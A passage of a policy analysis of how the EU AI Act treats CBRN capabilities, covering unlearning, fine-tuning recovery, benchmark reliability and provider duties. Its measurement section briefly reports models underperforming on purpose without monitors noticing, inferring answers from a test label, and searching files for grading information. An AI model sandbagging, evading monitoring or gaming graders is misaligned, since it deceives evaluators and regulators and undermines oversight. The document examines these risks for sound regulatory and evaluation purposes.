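Fine-tuning on the missing proteins almost fully restored performance. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than $80 of computing time. That is about 0.4% of the compute used for pre-training, and the one-third threshold is nearly 80 times higher. The compute needed rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle to recovery for much larger models. Training on material that the filter had allowed also restored some of the lost ability. This suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' finding about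 language models and unrelated text may not hold for biology models that scientists adapt to related tasks.

Maiwald and colleagues are more hopeful about controlling data. When they filtered out only some viral families, the models mostly kept their performance on the others, so they seemed to depend on examples from each family. Restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore limit what a model can learn about them, though most protein data is currently public. The researchers also used a single architecture and one training run per model, and they measured skill at predicting viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

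### Dangerous abilities made of harmless parts

Even perfectly removing a set of documents from a model might not remove a capability. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has lost all information about making a certain chemical may still be able to work out a route to it from ordinary chemistry. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), deleting all of a model's high-school chemistry knowledge as well would probably go too far.

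The same fact can also be useful or dangerous depending on who asks. Biosecurity staff need to know how pathogens spread, but an attacker would need to know this too. Barez and colleagues add that a model may need some dangerous knowledge to behave safely, because if it cannot recognise a hazard, it may fail to avoid it or warn a user about it.

Experiments give this concern mixed support. RMU damaged knowledge of introductory virology, which shows that current methods cannot cleanly separate neighbouring subjects. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, training on much less text from several biology sources made little difference to scores, which suggests that models can acquire similar abilities from other material. O'Brien and colleagues, however, removed a great deal of biothreat knowledge with no measurable loss elsewhere, but their models were small and poor at reasoning by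 current standards, and they tested recall of facts. The better a model reasons, the more it could reconstruct from what remains, so the problem is probably worst in the frontier models that the systemic-risk rules mainly cover.

A list of deleted documents would therefore be weak evidence in an application to the Commission. The provider would need to show how well the model performs on tasks that require combining knowledge, after a serious attempt to elicit that ability.

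O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better for removing precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for preventing tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. The Code of Practice's example of filtering concerns such tendencies, so it does not cover the case where filtering appears to work best. This is another reason to treat filtering out CBRN knowledge as a change in capability.

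### The model as notified, or as others can make it

A provider might notify the Commission of a model that scores at chance on biothreat questions but would regain its original score after a few hours of fine-tuning. The Act does not specify whether the Commission should assess the model as notified or as it would be after fine-tuning.

The provider's best textual argument is that Article 51(1)(a) concerns the capabilities a model has, and this model does not show CBRN capabilities. The provider could add that any capable model can learn a dangerous subject if trained on the right material. If every possible modification counted, removing knowledge could never count in a provider's favour, and the provider would be responsible for modifications made by others.

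Several arguments support considering what later fine-tuning could recover. Marino and colleagues note that the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. The phrase concerns effects rather than capabilities, so it does not settle the matter, but a provider can foresee that people will fine-tune a published model. Recital 110 mentions the potential to remove guardrails, and the Code requires evaluators to try as hard as a malicious user would. The Commission also justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original provider can anticipate smaller modifications. Every recovery measured in these studies used far less than a third of the original compute, so by the Commission's reasoning the original provider should have expected it.

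A workable test would separate knowledge still in the weights from knowledge somebody else would have to add. The Commission could compare how much training the model needs to regain the capability with how much a similar model that never learned the material needs to acquire it. If the unlearned model needs much less training, the capability was still present and should count. If it needs about as much, the modifier is supplying the knowledge. This test applies the formal definition of unlearning to how hard the knowledge is to relearn, which researchers can measure.

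Current unlearning methods would usually fail such a test. Well-executed filtering would usually pass, because a filtered model never learned the material. But passing does not make a model safe, since reversing the filtering can cost less than $100 where the data is available. The Commission would have good reason to consider that cost separately when it decides whether to designate a model for its impact. The test also requires a second model for comparison, and few providers would train one at full scale, so they would probably have to argue from smaller versions.

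### Open weights and access through a service

The answer should also depend on how the provider releases the model. Once the provider publishes the weights, it cannot stop others from restoring the knowledge or supplying it through a search tool. The Commission should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do after a realistic attempt to recover the knowledge. On present evidence, unlearning alone would give the provider almost no case for removing such a model from the category.

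A provider that keeps its weights private can prevent most of this. It decides whether customers may fine-tune the model, and Li and colleagues point out that it can repeat the unlearning after they do, before the changed model goes into use. It also controls which documents and tools the model can reach. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is serving trusted users.

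Unlearning is much more useful in this setting, but the legal argument for leaving the category is weaker in one respect. If the knowledge stays out of reach only because the provider controls the weights, the protection comes from access control. Access control is a safeguard, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for exclusion. A provider that left the category would also no longer have a duty under Article 55 to protect the weights from theft, although the removal would hold only as long as nobody stole them.

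Some newer techniques do not try to remove hazardous knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to use such knowledge only when a marker is present and to refuse otherwise. The provider's software inserts the marker, and the model refuses if a user types it into a prompt. Because the knowledge stays in the weights, the method resembles refusal training and would not support moving a model out of the systemic-risk category.

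Anthropic's removable modules are a harder case because the method is meant to let a company supply the full version to trusted users as well as a version without the module to others. Both versions come from the same pre-training run, so under the lifecycle rule they are the same model, and the Commission could assess it with the module in place. If a company deleted the virology module before publishing a model and kept no version that contained it, its position would be close to that of a company that had filtered its data. Two separately trained models, one filtered and one unfiltered, would each have their own status. The law therefore gives providers a reason to train two models, even though this is far more expensive and achieves much the same technical result.

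## Whether a change in CBRN capability can be measured reliably

The AI Act calls for two kinds of measurement. Classifying a model by its capabilities, or rebutting the compute presumption, requires comparing it with the most advanced models of the time. Deciding whether a modification was significant requires comparing the modified model with the version it came from.

Developers mostly test for CBRN ability to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, so they compare models with human experts. A score above the experts' is a useful warning, but it does not show that the model is at the frontier. In 2026, all 13 open models that Reflection AI tested beat the expert reference on both molecular biology and human pathogens.

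The available tests range from exams that software can mark to trials that take months. Tests that more closely resemble real misuse cost more and tend to give less precise results.

### Exam questions

Multiple-choice exams are the cheapest test. WMDP, a benchmark from Li and colleagues' work on unlearning, has 1,273 four-option questions on biology. A model only has to recognise the right answer, not produce it. Open-weight models already scored about 75% in 2024, which leaves limited room to measure improvement.

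The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, is harder. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Even with four statements there are 16 possible selections, so guessing would score about 6% at most. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists averaged 22.1%.

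The best models now score more than twice that. SecureBio measured 52.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any of the experts scored. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next model, and SecureBio measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. *Section 2*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in the company's own tests.

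The table shows some of the main biology tests, with results for two of OpenAI's 2026 models.

| Test | Size and format | Human experts | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions, select all true statements | 22.1% (average) | 57.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 questions, select all true statements | 31% (just above the median) | 66.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
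| World-Class Biology | 96 written answers | 14% (just above the average) | 67.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 short answers | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Tacit Knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% (most common expert answer) | 63.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

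SecureBio ran the first three tests and excluded questions the models refused. OpenAI ran the others and counted refusals as wrong answers, which greatly affects the last row.

Even tests with the same name can differ. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025. Between them, the developers used a dozen sets of chemistry and biology questions, including two versions of SecureBio's virology questions and three different selections from LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. A provider trying to show that its model is behind the frontier might find no other company's score on exactly the same test.

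### Written answers and longer tasks

World-Class Biology requires written answers about research problems that only a few specialists could solve. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, listing what a good answer must contain and which errors it must avoid. Other language models often mark the answers. Reflection AI used three models and took the majority verdict.

This test separates models better than the exams do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68%, while the best open model in Reflection AI's comparison scored 47.9%. The most capable model overall may not score highest, however. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described it at release as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but it scored 61.6%.

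In agentic tasks, a model works through a problem in many steps, using software tools. Such tasks are closer to real research, but each attempt can take hours, so the tests are small. Reflection AI ran two sets of DNA design tasks from SecureBio, with ten cases in each. In one set, three models succeeded on every attempt that counted, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten cases at least once. In the other, Beam ranked eleventh by its average score and fifth by its best score in three attempts. A legal test would have to specify whether to use the average or the best score. The best score is arguably more relevant to misuse, because a malicious user can keep trying, but only if that user can recognise a good answer.

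### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than without one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial entirely on computers. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet.

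People with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. However, only ten of the 57 people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so a large part of the result depends on those ten. Each of them worked both with and without the models, which removes some of the effect of differences between people.

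Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

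The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The models may still have helped with individual steps:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance.
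- People with the models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.
- When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The range of plausible values ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models did harm, to 2.62.

The two trials used models from the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on the VCT. The models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but any effect in the laboratory was too small for the trial to detect. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

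Hong and colleagues are cautious about what their result rules out. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the central tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two in five people given the models never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. More practised users or newer models could have done better.

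Trials are also too slow to keep up with new model releases. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial puts its cost at $1.9 million (METR, 2026), which is between METR's estimates for creating two benchmarks, VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). But the trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, and companies launched four frontier models while it was running. The researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are still informative.

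A trial could in principle compare two versions of the same model, but it would have to be large. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with the original model and 13.2% with the fine-tuned one. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. None of the trials described here tested a model before and after fine-tuning.

Differences are easier to detect when people write plans instead of doing laboratory work. In Anthropic's virology trial, according to *Section 2*, people without a model averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those using the most capable set-up of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.68. Small planning trials can still give misleading results. In Reflection AI's trial, a single participant produced most of the difference between the groups.

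### How large a difference has to be

A test contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is approximately:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Two models have to differ by more than the combined uncertainty of their scores. At 95% confidence, and with both scores close to p, the smallest difference that counts is:

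D = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

- WMDP biology, 1,273 questions at 70% correct: D = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,273) ≈ 3.6 percentage points
- VCT, 322 questions at 50% correct: D = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 322) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

The four closed models above scored between 52.0% and 57.8% on the VCT, which is too close to reliably distinguish any of them by this formula. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has only 100 questions, so scores near 50% or 60% have to differ by almost 14 points for the difference to be reliable. Reflection AI's 13 open models ranged from 48.3% to 61%, so even the highest and lowest scores were too close to distinguish.

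This makes the phrase "match or exceed" hard to apply. The best open model on that test was within six points of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a provider could not easily prove that its model was behind the frontier. On World-Class Biology the gap was about 20 points, which is significant despite the small number of questions. Whether an open model matches the frontier in biology therefore depends on which test the Commission chooses.

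The formula assumes that the two scores are independent, which is too pessimistic when both models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and a fine-tuned model will usually give the same answer as its parent. A better method ignores the questions on which the two agree. Let b be the number that only the modified model gets right and c the number that only the original gets right:

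Difference = (b − c) ÷ n

Margin at 95% confidence = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and runs the VCT on both versions. The modified model correctly answers 22 questions that the original got wrong, but misses 8 that the original got right. On the other 292, both versions are right or both are wrong. The score has risen by 14 ÷ 322, or 4.3 points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the change is real, although it would have needed a rise of 7.7 points if the two scores had been treated as independent.

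Comparing answers question by question is therefore a good way to test whether a modification changed a model. It requires access to both versions and to their individual answers. It usually helps less when comparing a model with another company's frontier model, because the two are more likely to fail on different questions.

Published margins of error can also understate the uncertainty in a score. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3, based on at least ten runs. With 322 questions, the standard error from question sampling alone is 2.8 points, so the ±0.3 can only describe how much the score varies when the model repeats the same questions. That margin is enough to show how well the model does on this exam, but claims about its ability in virology generally need the wider one.

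### Errors that would let a dangerous model out

Adding questions to a test does not reduce some errors, including those caused by weak elicitation. A model may perform far below its best if testers give it poor instructions, too little time or unsuitable software. In an example from outside biology, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* that the model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

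A provider that wants to leave the systemic-risk category has an incentive to make little effort to elicit its model's full capabilities, since a low score helps its case. The Code of Practice's requirement for serious elicitation is therefore at least as important as the choice of benchmark. Weak elicitation can also distort a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning. If a company tests the original model with basic software and the modified one with better software, it may mistake the effect of the software for an effect of training.

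Refusals cause a similar error when testers read them as ignorance. On OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test, GPT-6 Astra's score of 63.3% is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. It refused or only partly answered about 16 other questions. The score can therefore be:

- 38 ÷ 60 = 63%, if refusals count as wrong;
- 38 ÷ 44 = 86%, if testers leave them out;
- 54 ÷ 60 = 90%, if refusals count as correct.

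The expert baseline is 80%, so whether the model scores above or below the experts depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI uses the last method as a cautious upper limit. That is sensible for a company deciding on safeguards, but it would overstate the ability of a model that refuses questions it could not have answered.

Leaving out refusals also means that models may be scored on quite different questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so its score, which is higher than GPT-5.5's, is based on less than 10% of the questions. Refusals can be hard to recognise, too. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied much of the answer as a safer "alternative". Testing a version without refusal training avoids most of these problems. Providers can do this easily, but outsiders usually need their cooperation.

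A model might also deliberately do badly in tests. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform without the company's monitors noticing. A low score and a clean monitoring record therefore do not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, although this result does not mean that Astra held back in the biology tests. A provider could also train a model to fail a known set of questions, which would look the same as successful unlearning until someone tried to recover the knowledge.

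### Errors that would pull a harmless model in

Leaked questions can inflate a model's score. If a test and its answers are online, the model may have seen them in training and can answer from memory. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial found questions from two public benchmarks on the web. Developers can keep questions private, as OpenAI does with the Tacit Knowledge test, but then a provider contesting its model's status cannot check whether the questions are fair.

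Models can also pick up clues from the test itself. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because early versions of GPT-6 Astra had inferred the number of correct answers from a label containing "single_true". Reflection AI's staff read the records of its agentic tests and found several models reasoning about how the grader would judge them. Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their working files for information about the grading. They found nothing useful, but in a less carefully built test the search might have raised their scores.

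The largest error of this kind is treating a test score as a measure of real harm. The laboratory trial suggests that a model can beat nearly all virologists on an exam without making novices much more successful. If the Commission designated a small biology model because of its exam results, it might be regulating a model that explains biology well but does little to help novices cause harm. METR warns against relying too heavily on such trials, because they may underestimate what people could do after months of practice or with better tools built around the model. Novices are also only part of the concern. In an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the company now focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers.

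Saturation, when most models score near the top of a test, can cause either error. A mediocre model then appears to match the best ones, and a fine-tune that makes a model more dangerous produces no visible gain. OpenAI is considering retiring the Tacit Knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench for this reason. It has introduced harder tests based on laboratory data that is unpublished and therefore less likely to have leaked. In one, a model predicts how small changes affect the function of a human protein. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.60. The company acknowledges that the threshold was difficult to set and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

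All these errors have the opposite effect if they occur in the models used for comparison. If leaked questions inflate the frontier models' scores, other models look further behind than they are, and a provider could use the gap to argue that its model should be excluded. Testing every model under the same conditions would reduce this problem, but it requires access to competitors' models with their safeguards removed.

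Even a developer with full access to a model can be unsure whether it has crossed a capability threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but did not cross the company's threshold for novel ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### What European regulators have to work with

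General benchmarks are little help to regulators in measuring CBRN capability. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. It checked this method against a sample of 597 questions labelled by people. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned its unreliability. If the categories do not overlap, about 7% covered everything else in the Code, including CBRN. The study found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

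They concluded that public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show that a provider has assessed its risks properly. That conclusion is sound for the six benchmarks they studied, where more than half of the questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. They did not study WMDP or the VCT, so it remains unclear how good these specialised tests are.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked more on general capability than on CBRN. In its study discussed earlier, Pacchiardi and colleagues preferred to compare models across four broad cognitive domains, which dilutes narrow changes. If CBRN questions made up 1% of a broad exam and a model improved on them by 20 percentage points, its total would rise by only 0.2 points. The study's alternative, comparing answers question by question, is close to the method in the VCT example above and would suit CBRN much better.

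In 2025 the AI Office took a step towards testing CBRN risks itself by inviting bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one of the contracts covering CBRN. It does not appear to have published a set of CBRN tests or a score that would count as matching the frontier. Until it does, providers have to choose their own tests without knowing whether the Commission will accept them.

Public tests also cover biology much better than the rest of CBRN. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for both. Most radiological and nuclear tests are not public. A good question about nuclear weapons needs an answer that an expert can confirm, and nuclear-armed states classify much of that information. Publishing the answers could be a crime, and many of the people qualified to write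 them have security clearances that forbid it. Biology tests are easier to write because most of the field's research is public and the questions can cover harmless work that requires similar skills.

A provider that had removed nuclear knowledge from its model would therefore have trouble proving it. It could show that the model did badly on ordinary nuclear physics, but it would probably need a government laboratory to test anything closer to weapons. The Commission would depend on the same few laboratories, most of them outside the EU or controlled by a single member state.

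### Compute or capability tests

These errors strengthen the case for using training compute as the measure. Refusals, deliberate underperformance and leaked answers can distort a test score, but they don't affect a count of training compute. Errors in that count also matter less for the largest models. A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would remain far above the threshold even if the true figure were 30% lower, whereas a 30% error in a biology score could make a leading model look average. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common first measure for finding models that need closer examination.

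The provider of a model above the threshold bears the burden of proof, so an ambiguous test result leaves the model in the category. If classification rested on capability tests alone, a provider that wanted to keep its model out could exploit any weakness in them.

Even an imperfect capability test is more informative than training compute for deciding whether a modification has made a model more dangerous. Compute can be measured precisely, but a small CBRN fine-tune leaves the total practically unchanged, whatever it does to the model's abilities. Capability tests are noisy, but they can detect a change in those abilities. In the worked example, 322 questions were enough to detect a gain of 4.3 points.

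Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to biology skills in new models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat the expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, although its training probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. Beam, the best open model on that test, shows that outsiders cannot always check the count either. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

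6 × (2.34 × 10^10) × (2.38 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold, but Reflection AI then ran a very large reinforcement learning programme and has not published its total compute. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these figures whether Beam is above the threshold.

The tests are still useful despite measurement error, but their results should be used with allowance for uncertainty. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. For example, the Commission could treat a model as matching the frontier in virology unless it scored at least eight points below the frontier on the VCT. This would reduce the chance of missing a dangerous model because of an unlucky or badly run test. It would also count several open models as matching the frontier, including some that would give a novice little practical help in a laboratory.

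## Who must act when a fine-tune raises risk but changes no one's status

Good tests can show that a fine-tune has made a model more dangerous, but someone has to run them and act on the results. In the most likely case, a company fine-tunes another developer's model on biology, using far less than a third of the original compute. This raises the model's CBRN risk, but under the one-third rule the company is not a provider. Only providers have a duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risk, so in this case that duty could fall only on the original developer.

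### The original provider's continuing duty

If the original model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission expects ongoing measures, as well as more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Publishing the weights or opening a fine-tuning service would surely be a key decision, though the Guidelines give no examples.

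The Guidelines only imply that this assessment must cover what other people do to the model, by treating modifications above the one-third mark as the ones a provider cannot foresee. The inference is reasonable, because otherwise nobody would have to assess smaller modifications.

How well a provider can foresee a change depends on more than compute, because a small fine-tune on unusual data can be harder to predict than a large one on ordinary text. Other providers could try a biology fine-tune before release, as OpenAI did, but OpenAI's test did not cover fine-tuning by a biotechnology start-up on its own laboratory data.

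Article 55 requires the provider to manage the risks of its own model, but does not make it responsible for every version that others produce. A provider that tested realistic fine-tunes, reduced the risks it found and kept monitoring has probably complied, even if someone later makes a dangerous version. A similar question arises under EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the loss of control.

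### What the Code of Practice asks

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives more detail. Its preamble asks signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available when it runs. That passage concerns integration rather than further training, but other parts of the chapter cover fine-tuning:

- **Sources of risk.** Providers must consider how they release a model and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.
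- **Mitigations.** Safeguards must be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, including attacks by fine-tuning, given the way the provider releases the model. One of the examples is to give access in stages and hold back the weights at first.
- **Monitoring after release.** Providers must gather information about the model's capabilities and effects. They can do this by collecting users' reports, watching software repositories and public forums, and recording breaches of the terms of use.
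- **Updates.** If a provider has reason to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds, it must revise its report to the AI Office.

The Code also requires providers to decide who is responsible for these tasks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider could make the people who monitor risk responsible for tracking other companies' fine-tunes, but those people would need the staff, information and computing power to test what they find.

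A fine-tune that makes serious harm more likely does not by itself trigger the duty to report serious incidents, though the provider may have to update its risk report. The European Commission interprets "serious incident" as an event such as a death, serious harm to health or a major cybersecurity breach. Under the Code, a provider must make its first report of a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and of serious harm to health within 15 days.

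### When the provider keeps the weights

A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can do the most to limit the added risk. The training runs on computers it controls, so it can screen the customer's data, test the resulting model and switch it off. If the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the provider has Article 55 duties whether the Commission decides that the provider or the customer made the change. If it was the provider, the fine-tuned version is part of the provider's own model, and the provider must assess it directly. If it was the customer, the provider should still have anticipated the change.

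The main difficulty is the number of customers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models has thousands, and no provider could run a long biology evaluation for each. A provider could more realistically screen all training data automatically and test only the models whose data raised concerns.

Microsoft's service also has one company that developed the models and another that runs them for customers. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights but does not explain how this applies when a cloud company hosts another company's model.

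### Open weights from a provider in the category

A provider that publishes its weights has the same legal duty but far less control, because it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. It therefore has to do most of the work before release. It should assume that others can restore unlearned knowledge with little fine-tuning and, if they have suitable data, undo the effects of data filtering. If the model would pose an unacceptable risk after such training, the only reliable measure is to withhold the weights.

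After release, the provider can look for modified versions on public websites, but it cannot see what people do with private copies. If it finds a dangerous version, it can reconsider future releases, inform the AI Office and ask the website to remove that version. The AI Act gives it no right to make the modifier stop. The modifier may be the only one who knows what data went into the model, but has no duty under Article 55 to test the model or share that information.

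The Code's security commitment stops applying to a model once its weights are public, because they can no longer be stolen. The duty to assess and reduce risk continues, but the provider has few ways to fulfil it.

### Open weights from a provider outside the category

If the original model is outside the category, neither its provider nor the company that fine-tunes it has duties under Article 55, so no one has to assess systemic risk.

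A free and open-source release reduces the provider's duties further. According to the European Commission, the provider of such a model does not have to prepare technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, but neither would show how easily someone could make the model dangerous.

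A provider whose licence bans commercial use loses the open-source exemption and must document how it tested the model, including the results, though these tests need not cover CBRN risks. A licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety and still count as open-source, provided the restriction is proportionate. Such a ban could deter a legitimate company from releasing a dangerous version, but a malicious user would ignore it.

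OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may be such a model. OpenAI tested a fine-tuned version of it, though the Act would not have required this of a provider outside the category. Such providers can voluntarily follow the Code's commitments on systemic risk, so the gap matters most for those that choose not to.

| | Provider keeps the weights | Open weights, model in the category | Open weights, model outside the category |
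|---|---|---|---|
| Who has Article 55 duties? | Original provider, if its model is in the category | Original provider | No one |
| Can the original provider detect a fine-tune? | Yes | Only if someone publishes or reports it | Only if someone publishes or reports it, and it has no duty to look |
| Can it stop people using the fine-tuned model? | Yes | Not once they have copies | Not once they have copies |

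If the company that fine-tuned the model also built it into a product, the company may be the provider of an AI system, the Commission notes, and have to follow the rules for systems. Those rules depend mainly on what the system is for, so they may require little of a general biology assistant.

### An alert from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model even if the model is outside the systemic-risk category. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the category. The first ground suits a CBRN fine-tune better, because the panel would not have to show that the model was as capable as the most advanced models.

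The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs the support of a simple majority, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so at least 31 members would have to agree. They must describe the facts, give their reasons and provide a point of contact for the provider. The panel might struggle to provide a contact if an anonymous user had uploaded the fine-tuned model, although it could perhaps name the original developer.

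Article 90 refers here to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", which suggests that the legislators were mainly thinking of models in that category. But the first ground plainly covers any general-purpose model, and this wording is a weak reason to ignore it.

The panel can test an open model itself. For a closed one, it can ask the Commission to request information from the provider. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it may use its investigative powers or designate the model. Designation would create Article 55 duties only if the model had a provider. If the modifier did not count as a provider, the Commission could consider designating the original model because a cheap fine-tune makes it so dangerous. The original developer would then have duties, but only after it had published the weights.

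Companies that build AI systems on a model can also complain to the European Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. They can do so through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. The channel does not suit complaints about a fine-tuner that is not a provider, because that company has no provider duties to break.

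### Powers to investigate and intervene

The Commission's powers also apply mainly to providers. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. It could ask a fine-tuner for information informally, or argue that it needs the information to decide whether the fine-tuner is a provider. But it cannot use Article 91 to compel answers from a company that clearly is not a provider.

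Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check the provider's compliance, when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk category. This creates a circular problem for a model outside the category, because the Commission needs evidence of danger to designate the model but can investigate its systemic risks under Article 92 only if it is already in that category.

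An alert from the scientific panel may allow the Commission to investigate a model outside the systemic-risk category. Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and the alert can concern any general-purpose model. A provider could argue that Article 92 still limits investigations of systemic risk to models in the category. Allowing the investigation would better serve the purpose of the alerts, since the panel could otherwise report a risk that nobody had the power to examine.

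The problem is smaller for open models because the AI Office can download the weights and test them without using Article 92. For closed models, the European Commission can demand extensive access under its implementing regulation, including to the weights and anything the provider's own employees can access. Evaluators with the weights could fine-tune the model themselves. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

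Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to:

- comply with its ordinary duties under Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Tests that the AI Office ran on downloaded weights without using Article 92 would therefore not be enough for the second of these. The only explicit condition for the third is that the measure must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission might argue that it can therefore have a dangerous open model withdrawn even if the model is outside the category. The provider could object that it had broken no rule, and that the condition for ordering it to reduce risks would mean little if the Commission could order a complete withdrawal without meeting that condition.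 The text leaves room for either view. Even a successful recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

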